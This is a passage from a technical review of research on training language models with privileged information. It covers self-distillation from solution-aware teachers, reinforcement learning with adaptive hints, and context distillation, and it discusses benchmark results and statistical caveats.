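Arbitrage also has limits. Qiu and Agarwal took questions that students had never solved in 16 attempts with thinking off, and trained the students on them for 16 passes. Afterwards, the students solved these questions 3% to 7% of the time with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with it on. The question sets were small, so the 16 passes amounted to only 6 to 30 updates, and longer training might have done more.

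In the last stage of the audit, students trained directly on corrections of their own errors, written by a teacher with access to the solution. The students became better at predicting such corrections but no better at making them. When given a faulty start, they recovered less often than students trained with ordinary self-distillation. In the most extreme version, which replaced all self-distillation with corrections, accuracy on the five competitions fell 7.3 points below the untrained model at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points below it at 8 billion. This was a pilot with only 20 to 25 test questions, and the untrained models already solved around nine in ten of them.

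Solutions can still help. When both teacher and student have thinking on, a teacher without the solution provides no useful training signal, so any improvement must come from the solution. In that setting, models trained with ordinary self-distillation scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models. But Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts whatever the teacher would predict from the solution alone, raised scores 0.7 to 1.9 points above those of the untrained models.

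### Six versions of the same solution

A poor result with full solutions might only mean that full solutions are the wrong kind of help. To test this, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, built AMPLE-MATH, a dataset of 5,319 problems, each with six references that end in the same answer but differ in how much reasoning they contain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer directly under a thinking teacher, then tested it with thinking enabled on 384 other problems from the dataset. Before this training, the model scored about 80%.

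| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain over the untrained model, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.2 | 0.3 to 4.0 |
| Ordered key steps | 284 | 2.8 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 4.7 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
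| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 3.9 |

More than half of the best gain appeared without any reference, and using a wrong answer as the reference worked about as well as using none. The polished solution beat the reference-free control by 1.3 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.4. That benefit would be statistically significant as a single test, but it is not significant after a Holm correction for the six references that Zhang and colleagues compared with the control. If none of the references had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 26% of the time, so the correction requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With six tests, the best result needs a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and an interval of 0.2 to 2.4 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.02.

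The other model, SmolLM3-3B, benefited more. At step 50, the student whose teacher had the full reasoning in its prompt scored 2.0 points higher than the reference-free control. By step 100, all the students had fallen below the untrained model, though that student had fallen least.

Both results reverse when the students answer with thinking off. Full reasoning now puts SmolLM3 10.6 points behind instead of 2.0 ahead, and the Qwen student without a reference scores 10.8 points higher than the one whose teacher saw full reasoning. This agrees with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that solutions hold students back mainly when thinking is off. The Qwen students that did better with thinking off also wrote longer answers, and they lost their lead when Zhang and colleagues graded only about the first 4,000 tokens.

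### Training a student to disagree with its teacher

If informed teachers make students write less, moving away from such a teacher might make them write more. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, tried this with a method they call Teacher Reversal Alignment. Write p(v) for the student's probability for token v and q(v) for the informed teacher's. The student trains towards a target proportional to

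p(v) × [p(v)/q(v)]ⁿ,

which raises tokens that the student likes more than the teacher does. The number n sets the strength of the reversal. In the quadratic example, the student gave "1" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gave them 0.1 and 0.9. With n = 1, the target is 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "2", the teacher's preference turned upside down. With n = 0.1 it is about 0.55 and 0.45.

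This is a perverse way to teach factorising, since the teacher was right about the "2". Yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from about 14% to 41.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 23% to 67.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 73.8% for Qwen3-8B, while answers became roughly four to six times as long. When the teacher saw a solution to a different problem, accuracy peaked at 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. These peaks were higher than those reached with the correct solution at the same reversal strength.

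He and colleagues explain this by looking at which tokens' probabilities change when the teacher is shown a solution. Words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait" were among those that changed most often, and the solution tended to make them less likely. An irrelevant solution had nearly the same effect. Among tokens that both kinds of solution shifted noticeably, more than 91% moved in the same direction. On this account, an informed teacher controls how much the student thinks, and training the student away from that teacher makes it think more.

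Longer answers alone aren't enough to raise accuracy much, however. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's own, training away from the teacher stretched Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the length limit but raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points.

The experiment is also narrow. He and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and kept thinking mode off. They chose the best checkpoints using the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, which inflates the scores on that exam, and they tested irrelevant solutions only on those problems. The main gains carried over to six other sets of questions, including science and logic, so checkpoint selection cannot account for all of them. It was essential to stop training at the right moment, because with n = 1 every answer ran into the length limit by step 60 and accuracy fell to zero.

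The untrained model may also have had most of this ability. Qiu and Agarwal measured 47.8% on the same test for untrained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, which is more than the 41.0% the model reached after reversal. Their sampling settings were somewhat different.

### How a cap on the loss can do the same thing

The cap that Zhao and colleagues put on each vocabulary item's share of the loss can also make ordinary self-distillation push a student away from its teacher. In the quadratic example, the share for "2" is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.53, and the share for "1" is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.16. The usual cap of 0.05 reduces the share for "2" to 0.05, and a small change in the student's probability for "2" no longer affects that share. Training can then lower the loss only by raising the probability of "1", which is already too high, to make its share more negative. Training pushes the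 student's raw score for "2" down by 0.05 units with the cap, instead of up by 0.4 without it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* that this happens to every capped token. As long as the same tokens stay capped, the loss keeps falling as their probability approaches zero. They then trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B students, with the students in each pair differing only in the cap. The capped students were 25 to 450 times as likely to end an answer in endless repetition, because leaving a repetition often required a token that the teacher favoured but the capped loss made less likely. No student in either group clearly beat the untrained model.

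The size of the cap matters a great deal. He et al. set it to 0.0000001, so small that almost any token the teacher prefers exceeds it. With that cap, Qwen3-8B moved steadily away from its teacher, its answers grew from about 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

This may explain some of the strangest results with shuffled solutions, because the content of a solution would hardly matter if the students improved by moving away from their teachers. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 45.0% with correct solutions, and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems. Shrestha and Tessier's students averaged 59.5% with correct solutions and 67.6% with mismatched ones. Teacher and student both had thinking off in these runs. Shrestha and Tessier used the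 same tiny cap as He and colleagues, and Ichihara and colleagues followed the setup of Zhao and colleagues, whose published scripts use similarly tiny caps when thinking is off.

With larger caps, the correct solution looks more useful. Zhang and colleagues used a cap of 0.05 and found that replacing a solution with one from another problem lowered scores by about two points, in two comparisons with one seed each. Shrestha and Tessier used a cap of 0.06 for the students they improved by adding the correct solution. Ichihara and colleagues' smallest student, which had a thinking teacher, doesn't fit this pattern well because it did as well with shuffled solutions as with correct ones. A direct test would repeat the shuffled control at several caps and change nothing else.

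Whether the student improves depends on the text in the teacher's prompt. Ichihara and colleagues showed the teacher of Qwen3-4B the same algebra example for every training problem, and the student reached 35.8% on the 2024 AIME. With an error in the example, the student reached 36.0%. But when the example was just the sum 1 + 1, accuracy fell from 23.2% before training to 5.2%, and answers became about three times as long as with the algebra example. When the teacher saw solutions to physics problems, the student also did worse than before training and often repeated itself without end.

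### Does leakage explain the failures?

Yang and colleagues blame the failures of self-distillation on information leakage, in which leftover training signal encodes links between problems and solutions in the student's parameters. Heakl and colleagues accept this explanation.

But students also get worse when there is no solution to leak. SmolLM3 fell below its starting point under a reference-free teacher, and fell further than under a teacher with full reasoning. Ichihara and colleagues saw accuracy decline in longer training even though their teachers were given only solutions to other problems. The repetitions that Huang and colleagues traced to the cap are another cause, but they don't explain every decline. Two of the four uncapped students in that study also lost accuracy with few repetitions, and Qiu and Agarwal saw a late decline in an uncapped run.

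Giving the teacher solutions does cause harm in some settings. Kaur and colleagues found a 4-point difference when they added solutions to a larger teacher's prompt. In a similar comparison by He and colleagues, with a different teacher and thinking off, the student averaged 53.6% over seven tests without solutions and 51.2% with them. Qiu and Agarwal also trained a non-Qwen model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, using an uncapped loss. Its score fell from 55.8% to 52.4% with the ordinary informed teacher but rose to 58.5% when they discounted the solution-only part of the teacher's predictions.

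However, the student could be harmed without memorising solutions. If irrelevant solutions discourage "wait" and "maybe" almost as reliably as relevant ones do, the student can learn to avoid these words without learning anything about a particular solution. It is less clear that avoiding them causes the harm. When Zhang and colleagues removed the training pressure on these words for students that answered directly, neither the students' accuracy nor their use of the words changed much.

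Accuracy under different teachers does not measure how often a model leaks in the narrow sense, by citing a solution that isn't there.

The studies also disagree about whether students approach their teachers at all.

| Study | Training | Gap between teacher and student (KL divergence) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Teacher copied afresh from the student every 10 steps | Dips, then stays near its starting level | Peaks within 10 to 20 steps, then falls |
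| He and colleagues | Frozen teacher, no cap | Falls, from 0.064 to 0.045 for Qwen3-1.7B | Falls, from 14.8% to 9.4% |
| He and colleagues | Frozen teacher, tiny cap | Rises | Rises |

These measurements conflict less than they seem to. Each time Yang and colleagues refreshed the teacher, it took on the student's latest behavior but still had the solution in its prompt, so a gap could reopen even if the student had been learning well. If they also kept the original cap, part of the training was pushing the student away from the teacher. In the cleanest case, a frozen teacher with no cap, the gap shrinks. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts only that the gap has a minimum above zero.

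Students got *worse* as they approached the informed teacher, which is harder to reconcile with the leakage account. A poor target would explain this without any leftover noise. A larger gap between teacher and student also does not mean that there is more to learn. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reference and found that the initial gap did not predict which students would do best.

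### Thirty questions and one family of models

Many of these comparisons rest on 30-question AIME exams, where each question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance on every question and tries each one once, its score will typically land about 9 points above or below 50%. Researchers reduce this noise by sampling many answers per question, but that doesn't make the 30 questions representative of mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' reference-free runs, the gain was 8.2 points on the 2024 exam (interval 3.6 to 13.2) and 1.7 points on the 2025 exam (interval −1.9 to 5.4).

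Ichihara and colleagues tested their student on 30 algebra problems. It scored 59.1% when its teacher saw geometry examples and 57.4% when its teacher saw algebra examples. One problem, on the border between the two subjects, produced the whole difference. Without that problem, the student scored 0.4 points higher when its teacher saw algebra examples.

Taking more samples also doesn't measure how much two runs of the same training would differ. Ichihara and colleagues, Shrestha and Tessier, and He and colleagues each trained only one student per condition, so small differences between their conditions are weak evidence. Qiu and Agarwal used three seeds for their main comparison, and differences of 8 and 15 points are much larger than the variation among those runs.

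The choice of checkpoint can create a difference too. When Zhang and colleagues scored more of each long answer, the advantage was under one point at the same training step. The apparent gain was about four points, mostly because those runs were stopped at step 25 instead of step 50. Grading also adds error. In one test, Qiu and Agarwal had other models recheck a sample of answers that their automatic checker had marked wrong. Between 16% and 65% turned out to be right, depending on the size of the student. They used the corrected grades for that test.

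Most of the students in these studies are Qwen3 models, which perform much better with thinking on than with it off. They can therefore improve a lot without gaining any new knowledge, and a model without such a gap might gain nothing from reasoning arbitrage. SmolLM3 is the only model from another family for which these studies compared teachers with and without a reference, and the reference helped it more than it helped Qwen.

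## Do models trained by reinforcement learning with hints still perform without them?

Models trained with hints often still perform well without them, provided the hints appear only on problems the model has just failed. On unguided tests, models trained this way usually score one to three points higher than models trained without hints. A model that always has a hint in its prompt during training can score far lower than one trained without hints.

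In this kind of training, the student itself reads the hint and is rewarded for the answers it writes. It doesn't have to match a better-informed teacher, so the imitation gap doesn't arise in its usual form. The danger is that the student practises an easier task than the one it will face at deployment.

### How a hint restores the signal

GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, because all the advantages are zero. Suppose a model fails all four attempts at x² − 11x + 24 = 0. The developer then adds the hint "look for two numbers with product 24 and sum 11". If two of four new attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so training can again favour the successful attempts.

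Liao and colleagues, whose self-hinting method is called SAGE, compare this to a gate. The average squared advantage is 1 in any group with mixed results, however many rollouts succeeded, and 0 in any other group. When the gate is closed because every rollout failed, the student may still be able to solve the problem with more attempts than the group allows. Over 500 steps of ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a correct rollout for 40.2% of its training problems, and hints reduced that share to 30.0%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share was already only 1.3% without hints and fell to 1.0% with them.

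The hint also has to suit the student. If a student always fails with one hint and always succeeds with another, its average success rate is 50%, but neither hint ever produces a mixed group. SAGE therefore has the current student write new hints from the reference solution as training proceeds. When Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems it had never solved, training with fresh hints led to benchmark scores 2.0 points higher than training with ten hints per problem written in advance.

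### Which prompt gets the credit?

When a model succeeds with a hint, training can make its answer more probable after either the prompt with the hint or the prompt without it. Training on the prompt with the hint helps the model answer without one only indirectly, through shared parameters. Training on the prompt without the hint uses answers the model would seldom have written unaided.

Guide, a method from Nath and colleagues, trains the model as if it had produced the output from the prompt without the hint. It multiplies each token's update by an importance weight, which is the token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint.

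Suppose the student writes the correct factors with probability 0.9 when it sees the hint and 0.01 when it doesn't. The factors would then appear in about 900 of 1,000 hinted rollouts, but in only about 10 of 1,000 unhinted ones. Weighting each hinted appearance by 0.01/0.9, or 1/90, makes the 900 count as 10.

This limits how far training pushes the student towards steps that only the hint justified, but it also gives little credit to the steps the student most needs to learn. In Nath and colleagues' analysis, if the average advantage of the guided answers stays the same, the extra improvement from guidance is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the student's unguided success rate and k is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the extra improvement is greatest when p is 1/9, about 44 times smaller when p is 0.001, and zero when p is 0.

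The weights are also only a partial correction. Each one adjusts for the hint's effect on a single token, but not for its effect on the preceding text. A full correction would multiply together the ratios for every token in the answer, and for a long answer the product would usually be close to zero.

Guide pools the failed unhinted attempts with the hinted ones before it computes advantages. If eight unhinted attempts fail and four of eight hinted ones succeed, the average reward over all 16 is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the eight unhinted failures also contribute to training. Liao and colleagues object to this kind of pooling in another method, Scaf-GRPO, because it averages rewards from two different prompts.

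Nath and colleagues also had to remove GRPO's clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the ratio to a narrow band around 1. With clipping, Guide's training diverged after about 50 steps. They attribute this to clipping inflating the ratios, most of which are small for hinted rollouts. The formula suggests a further problem, because a token whose ratio is below the band gets an update in a successful rollout but not in a failed one. Clipping would therefore push the student towards successful hinted answers without pushing it away from failed ones.

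SAGE instead keeps the hint in the prompt when updating the student. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, this scored 59.2% on benchmarks, against 56.5% for a version that used the hint to generate answers but dropped it from the update. They don't describe correcting that version's update with weights like Guide's, so the result is evidence against dropping the hint without a correction, but it doesn't show whether SAGE or Guide is better.

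Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found a more serious harm from uncorrected credit. (This Yang is not the lead author of *Self-Distilled RLVR*.) The student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained on physics problems. When all its attempts at a problem failed, Yang replaced up to four of them with correct answers from a teacher that had seen how to set the problem up. Yang then credited these answers as if they came from the bare prompt, without weights to correct for the difference. The share of problems the student solved rose from 12% to 59% on those that received teacher answers, and from 17% to 31% on those that did not. But on 87 held-out problems, the student scored 4 to 5 points below two students trained without any help.

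*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter instead of weights. RGPO runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the student's unhinted attempts and adds a small amount of supervised training on hinted answers, with the hint deleted. It uses a hinted answer only if that answer earns a higher reward than every unhinted attempt at the same problem.

### When hints come and go

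On each visit to a problem, the student first tries without a hint. If every attempt fails, SAGE gives a mild hint, then up to two stronger ones, and stops as soon as an attempt succeeds. The hints therefore phase out as the student improves, with no preset schedule, and Liao and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used fewer of them as training went on. A faster version, SAGE-Light, chooses the hint level based on the student's success on its previous visit to the problem and never lowers it. SAGE-Light took about half as long to train but scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower, possibly because the hints stayed in place or because the student made fewer attempts.

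RGPO reveals the opening part of a reference solution. If all unhinted attempts at a problem fail, it reveals one more segment on the next pass through the data, and if any succeeds, it reveals one fewer. With four unhinted attempts, the revealed part tends to shrink once the student solves the problem without hints more than 16% of the time, because four attempts are then more likely than not to include a success.

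Partial solutions help because success on a long problem requires several correct steps in a row. If a solution has four difficult steps and the student gets each right once in 16 attempts, it gets all four right once in 65,536. With the first three steps given, it succeeds once in 16. After it has learnt the last step, the developer can withhold the third too, and so on until no steps are given. Phan and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the initial success rate is p, the expected training time grows in proportion to 1/p without hints, but no faster than the logarithm of 1/p with their schedule. For a success rate of one in 65,536, 1/p is 65,536 and its logarithm is about 11, ignoring constant factors.

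Several other methods also give the student part of a correct solution during training. R3 (Xi et al., 2024) starts the student near the end of the solution and then moves the starting point back. AdaBack (Amani et al., 2025) adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each problem according to the student's success. QuestA (Li et al., 2025) puts a partial solution in the training prompt. POPE (Qu et al., 2026) supplies the opening of a reference solution and, like SAGE, updates the student with that opening still in the prompt.

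The opening of a solution has an advantage over other hints because the student could have written it. Whatever the student learns about finishing from that point should also apply when it gets there unaided. But it still has to learn to write the opening itself, so the developer has to shorten the opening or mix in problems without hints.

### What low reliance guarantees

Xia and colleagues ask which hints leave the student able to work without them. Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints and penalises hint reliance, defined as the log-probability of an answer with the hint minus its log-probability without it.

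They derive a bound on unhinted success from this quantity. Let p_h be the student's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. For any correct answer a, the probability of writing a equals the probability of being correct times the probability of a among correct answers:

P_h(a) = p_h × P_h(a | correct)

P(a) = p × P(a | correct)

Reliance is the logarithm of the ratio of the left-hand sides, so it splits into two parts:

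ln [P_h(a) / P(a)] = ln(p_h / p) + ln [P_h(a | correct) / P(a | correct)].

Now average over the correct answers that the student writes with the hint. The last term becomes the KL divergence between correct answers with the hint and correct answers without it. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average reliance is at least ln(p_h / p). Rearranging gives

p ≥ p_h × e^(−reliance).

If the student succeeds 60% of the time with the hint, a reliance of 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 22% without it, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.4%.

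The bound compares the same student with and without the hint at a single moment, so it does not predict the effect of training on the hinted answers. It also implies that a hint can have low reliance only if the student was already fairly close to solving the problem. A student with a 22% success rate fails eight times in a row only about 14% of the time. If the student's unhinted success rate is only 0.1%, any hint that raises it to 60% has a reliance of at least ln 600, or about 6.4.

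Reliance also adds up across the tokens of an answer. HiLL divides the total by the number of tokens, which makes long and short answers comparable, but the bound depends on the total. For example, a 500-token answer with a total reliance of 5 averages 0.01 per token. At HiLL's usual setting, the hint writer would keep 97% of its reward for that answer, although the bound guarantees only 0.4% unhinted success.

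For longer answers, the bound is too low to be useful. Yang measured a total reliance of 400 to 580 for correct physics answers written with a hint, so the minimum success rate that the bound guarantees without the hint is below 10^(−170). Yang concludes that the bound gives no reason to expect transfer in this case. The bound doesn't rule transfer out either, because reliance also rises when a hint only changes the wording of a correct answer. Xia and colleagues saw this when they introduced hints with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you". The student began its answers with "Given the hint", which it was unlikely to write otherwise, so they removed the introductory phrase.

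Penalising reliance seems to help. It raised average accuracy in mathematics from 23.7% to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 42.7% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hints also became shorter. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the penalised hint writer wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the student introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The unpenalised one wrote a 108-word hint that defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The student succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

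Another published example shows a weakness in the measure. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and the penalised hint says the result is "just above 25", although the answer is exactly 25. HiLL is meant to reject hints that give away the answer, but the reliance penalty would do little to discourage them. If a hint raises the probability of writing "25" from 0.01 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, it adds 4.5 to the reliance of the whole answer, but only 0.009 per token if the answer is 500 tokens long.

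### Taking the hint away

Nath and colleagues tested the effect of giving hints on every rollout. GPT-4o wrote the hints by turning human-written solutions into general advice that did not reveal the steps. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with hints only on problems where every attempt had failed, it averaged 51.0% on seven benchmarks without hints. When it was trained with hints on every rollout, it averaged 41.0%, only slightly above the untrained model's 38.4% and well below the 49.3% it reached with ordinary GRPO. Giving hints whenever fewer than a quarter of attempts succeeded worked almost as well as waiting for every attempt to fail, at 50.5%. The exact threshold therefore matters much less than leaving the model some problems to attempt without hints.

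Phan and colleagues found that a student with a full solution in its prompt earned high rewards almost at once by copying the answer in a few tokens, but its reward on validation problems without hints stayed low. They examined this shortcut in a simulation where each problem requires a series of choices. Hard problems include four choices on which the student initially has a one-in-16 chance of choosing correctly. The student can also skip the reasoning and pick one of 100 final answers. The full hint includes the final answer, and some hints recommend wrong steps.

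| Training in the simulation | Hard training problems, no hint | New hard problems, no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full hint always present, credit to the hinted prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Full hint always present, filtered answers credited to the bare prompt | 71.2% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive hint, credit to the hinted prompt | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive hint, unfiltered answers credited to the bare prompt | 18.7% | 12.8% |
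| Adaptive hint, filtered answers credited to the bare prompt (RGPO) | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The third row shows that crediting the bare prompt does not protect against dependence on the hint if the hint contains the answer. The student memorised answers to its training problems and could only guess on new ones. The fifth row shows the harm from trusting every hinted answer when some hints are wrong.

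Phan and colleagues designed the simulation around the difficulties that RGPO addresses, so the near-perfect score in the last row is weak evidence about language models. The poor result for crediting the hinted prompt also conflicts with SAGE's success. Training lasted only 48 updates, and the student in that condition was becoming more likely to make each individual choice correctly, though not yet to make four correct choices in a row.

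Yang tested a hint that described the physical setup of a problem, such as which principle applies. The chance that the hint appeared fell steadily from 100% to zero over 60 updates. While it was present, the share of setup claims that the student stated rose from 55% to 92%, but the increase did not last after the hint was removed. On 59 problems that the student had failed without the hint and solved with it, correct answers written with the hint stated 62 of the 68 setup claims examined, while answers written without it late in training stated 12 of 57.

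The faded hint did not clearly improve performance on the held-out problems either. The student trained with it scored 0.9 points higher than one trained without hints (interval −1.4 to +3.2) and 1.9 points higher than another (interval −0.1 to +3.9). General advice with no information about the problem did about as well as the hint.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The table compares students trained with hints to students trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. All were tested without hints, Yang's student in physics and the rest in mathematics.

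| Study | Student | When the hint appears | Prompt that gets the credit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | After every attempt fails | Bare, with weights | +1.7 |
| Nath and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Always | Bare, with weights | −8.4 |
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | After every attempt fails | Hinted | +2.0 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After every attempt fails | Hinted | +1.2 |
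| Liao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | After every attempt fails | Hinted | +1.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | After every attempt fails | Hinted | +2.7 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After every attempt fails | Hinted | +3.1 |
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | After failures on the previous pass | Bare, after filtering | +7.1 |
| Yang | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Less and less often, by timetable | Hinted | +0.9 or +1.9 |

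The choice of prompt for the update does not separate the gains from the losses, since training has succeeded with both choices. The clearest contrast is between Nath and colleagues' two runs, which differ only in when the hint appears. In one, the model gets a hint only after failing, so it still practises without hints throughout training. In the other, it always has a hint.

Yang's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three points. It could have missed a benefit the size of SAGE's gains over GRPO, which were between 1.2 and 2.0 points. The finding that the student stopped stating the setup is more informative because it concerns the hinted behaviour itself. The benchmark studies report final scores and do not check whether the student still takes the steps the hints suggested.

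The similarity between training and test problems may matter too. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, about seven accepted hinted answers per run were enough, because the same difficult choices recur in many problems. Competition mathematics also reuses techniques, so learning one from a hinted problem could help on a test. Yang's held-out physics problems came mostly from a different collection than the hardest training problems. When Yang's student trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems without hints, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but the training had no effect on 293 others. The failure to transfer may therefore come from small-scale reinforcement learning in general.

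A student can train with a hint in every prompt and still improve. QuestA puts a partial solution in every training prompt, and a related method, KnowRL, gives hints on about four prompts in five. Yang tested the released models on 276 recent competition problems with a limit of 24,000 tokens. QuestA's model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, and KnowRL's scored 10.8 points higher. A third model with the same starting point, trained without hints, gained 4.4 points. QuestA's gain would have been larger if its answers had not grown longer, because it finished only 63% of them within the limit, down from 93%. The models also differ in training data and length of training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hints contributed.

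Of the 20 models Yang tested, the same two also did best on new physics problems. On a harder set, the starting model failed 414 problems in all eight attempts. QuestA's model solved 10 of these in at least four of eight attempts, and KnowRL's solved 9. After a closer check of the answers, 13 of those 19 successes stood. KnowRL trained on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems may explain the two models' lead better than the hints do.

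Some of the benchmark gains may come from extra computation. SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and HiLL took 2.6 times as long per step. Liao and colleagues and Xia and colleagues compared methods after the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation. Giving GRPO two or three times as many attempts per problem would also produce more mixed groups. They also reported each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which can exaggerate small differences.

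The gains also vary between settings. When Nath and colleagues doubled the context length to 8,000 tokens, Guide's lead over GRPO shrank to 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. The 7.1-point lead that Phan and colleagues report is unusually large. In the same comparison, QuestA and another hint method, GHPO, did no better than GRPO.

The main comparisons for Guide, SAGE and HiLL also include nothing like Yang's block of general advice. Without it, it is hard to tell whether their students learnt from the hints' content or would have improved as much with any prompt change that produced a few correct answers.

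## What kinds of guidance can a model absorb and then do without?

A model can most easily do without guidance that was the same for every problem in training. It can learn to always follow a persona, a set of rules or a general method, because these still apply after they are removed from the prompt, whereas the answer to one problem doesn't help it solve the next.

The averaging result explains the difference. If every training example has the same prompt, the student has no hint to guess, so the lowest possible distillation loss is zero and the student can in principle match the teacher exactly. Suppose the prompt asks for a formal tone, and the teacher therefore opens 80% of its replies with "Certainly". The student can learn to give "Certainly" a probability of 0.8 as the first word, which brings its loss on that token to zero.

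### Replacing a prompt with training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to behave as it did with one. Their prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Call the prompt C, the original model p₀ and the student p_θ, and let X be text from a large corpus. Training minimises

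L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

The original model predicts each text with the conversations in front of it, and the student learns to make the same predictions without them.

Context distillation is meant to make a model behave as if the conversations were still in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have a different effect. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list teaches the model that such lists are common, but does not lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

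The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. In direct comparisons, crowd workers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the idea to instructions for particular tasks. The teacher sees an input x with detailed instructions and writes an output y, which may include working. A function f keeps only the final answer. Training then maximises the average of

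log P_S( f(y) | short prompt containing x ).

In one experiment, the teacher saw instructions that described a task and gave four examples, while the student saw only the input. The student's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, about three quarters of the way to the teacher's 43.4.

A student in this position has to infer the task from the input, and it can learn the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues gave four tasks a number each and trained a student to perform the task whose number it saw. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number had appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student was 68% accurate with the right number and 61% accurate with a wrong one. It was mostly ignoring the number, which it could do by, for example, classifying the sentiment of anything that looked like a film review. When they mixed the inputs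 across tasks, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

### Training on the student's own answers

Those methods are off-policy, because the student learns from text it did not write. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student answer without the prompt while a teacher that sees the prompt scores each token. For an answer y to input x, the loss is

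(1/|y|) × Σₜ KL( P_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P_T(· | C, x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The procedure is nearly the same as on-policy self-distillation with a reference solution, apart from the contents of the teacher's prompt. Here C is either a system prompt or a list of lessons that a model drew from earlier problems, and never the solution to the current one.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student in each case. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are grid puzzles.

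| Task and student | No prompt | Prompt in view | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |

The distilled students did better than the same model given the prompt. On medical questions, the prompt added 7.0 points and on-policy distillation added 16.9, so the student must have gained something besides the prompt's direct effect. It had also practised on 50 batches of similar questions, and it may have learned a more reliable answer format from the teacher's scores. A control in which the teacher is given an irrelevant prompt of the same length would help separate these effects, but the main comparisons do not include one.

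Distillation can also pass on guidance that does not help the student when placed in its prompt. When Ye and colleagues put lessons written by a larger model into a smaller model's prompt, the smaller model did worse. It improved when it learnt from a larger teacher that had the lessons in its prompt.

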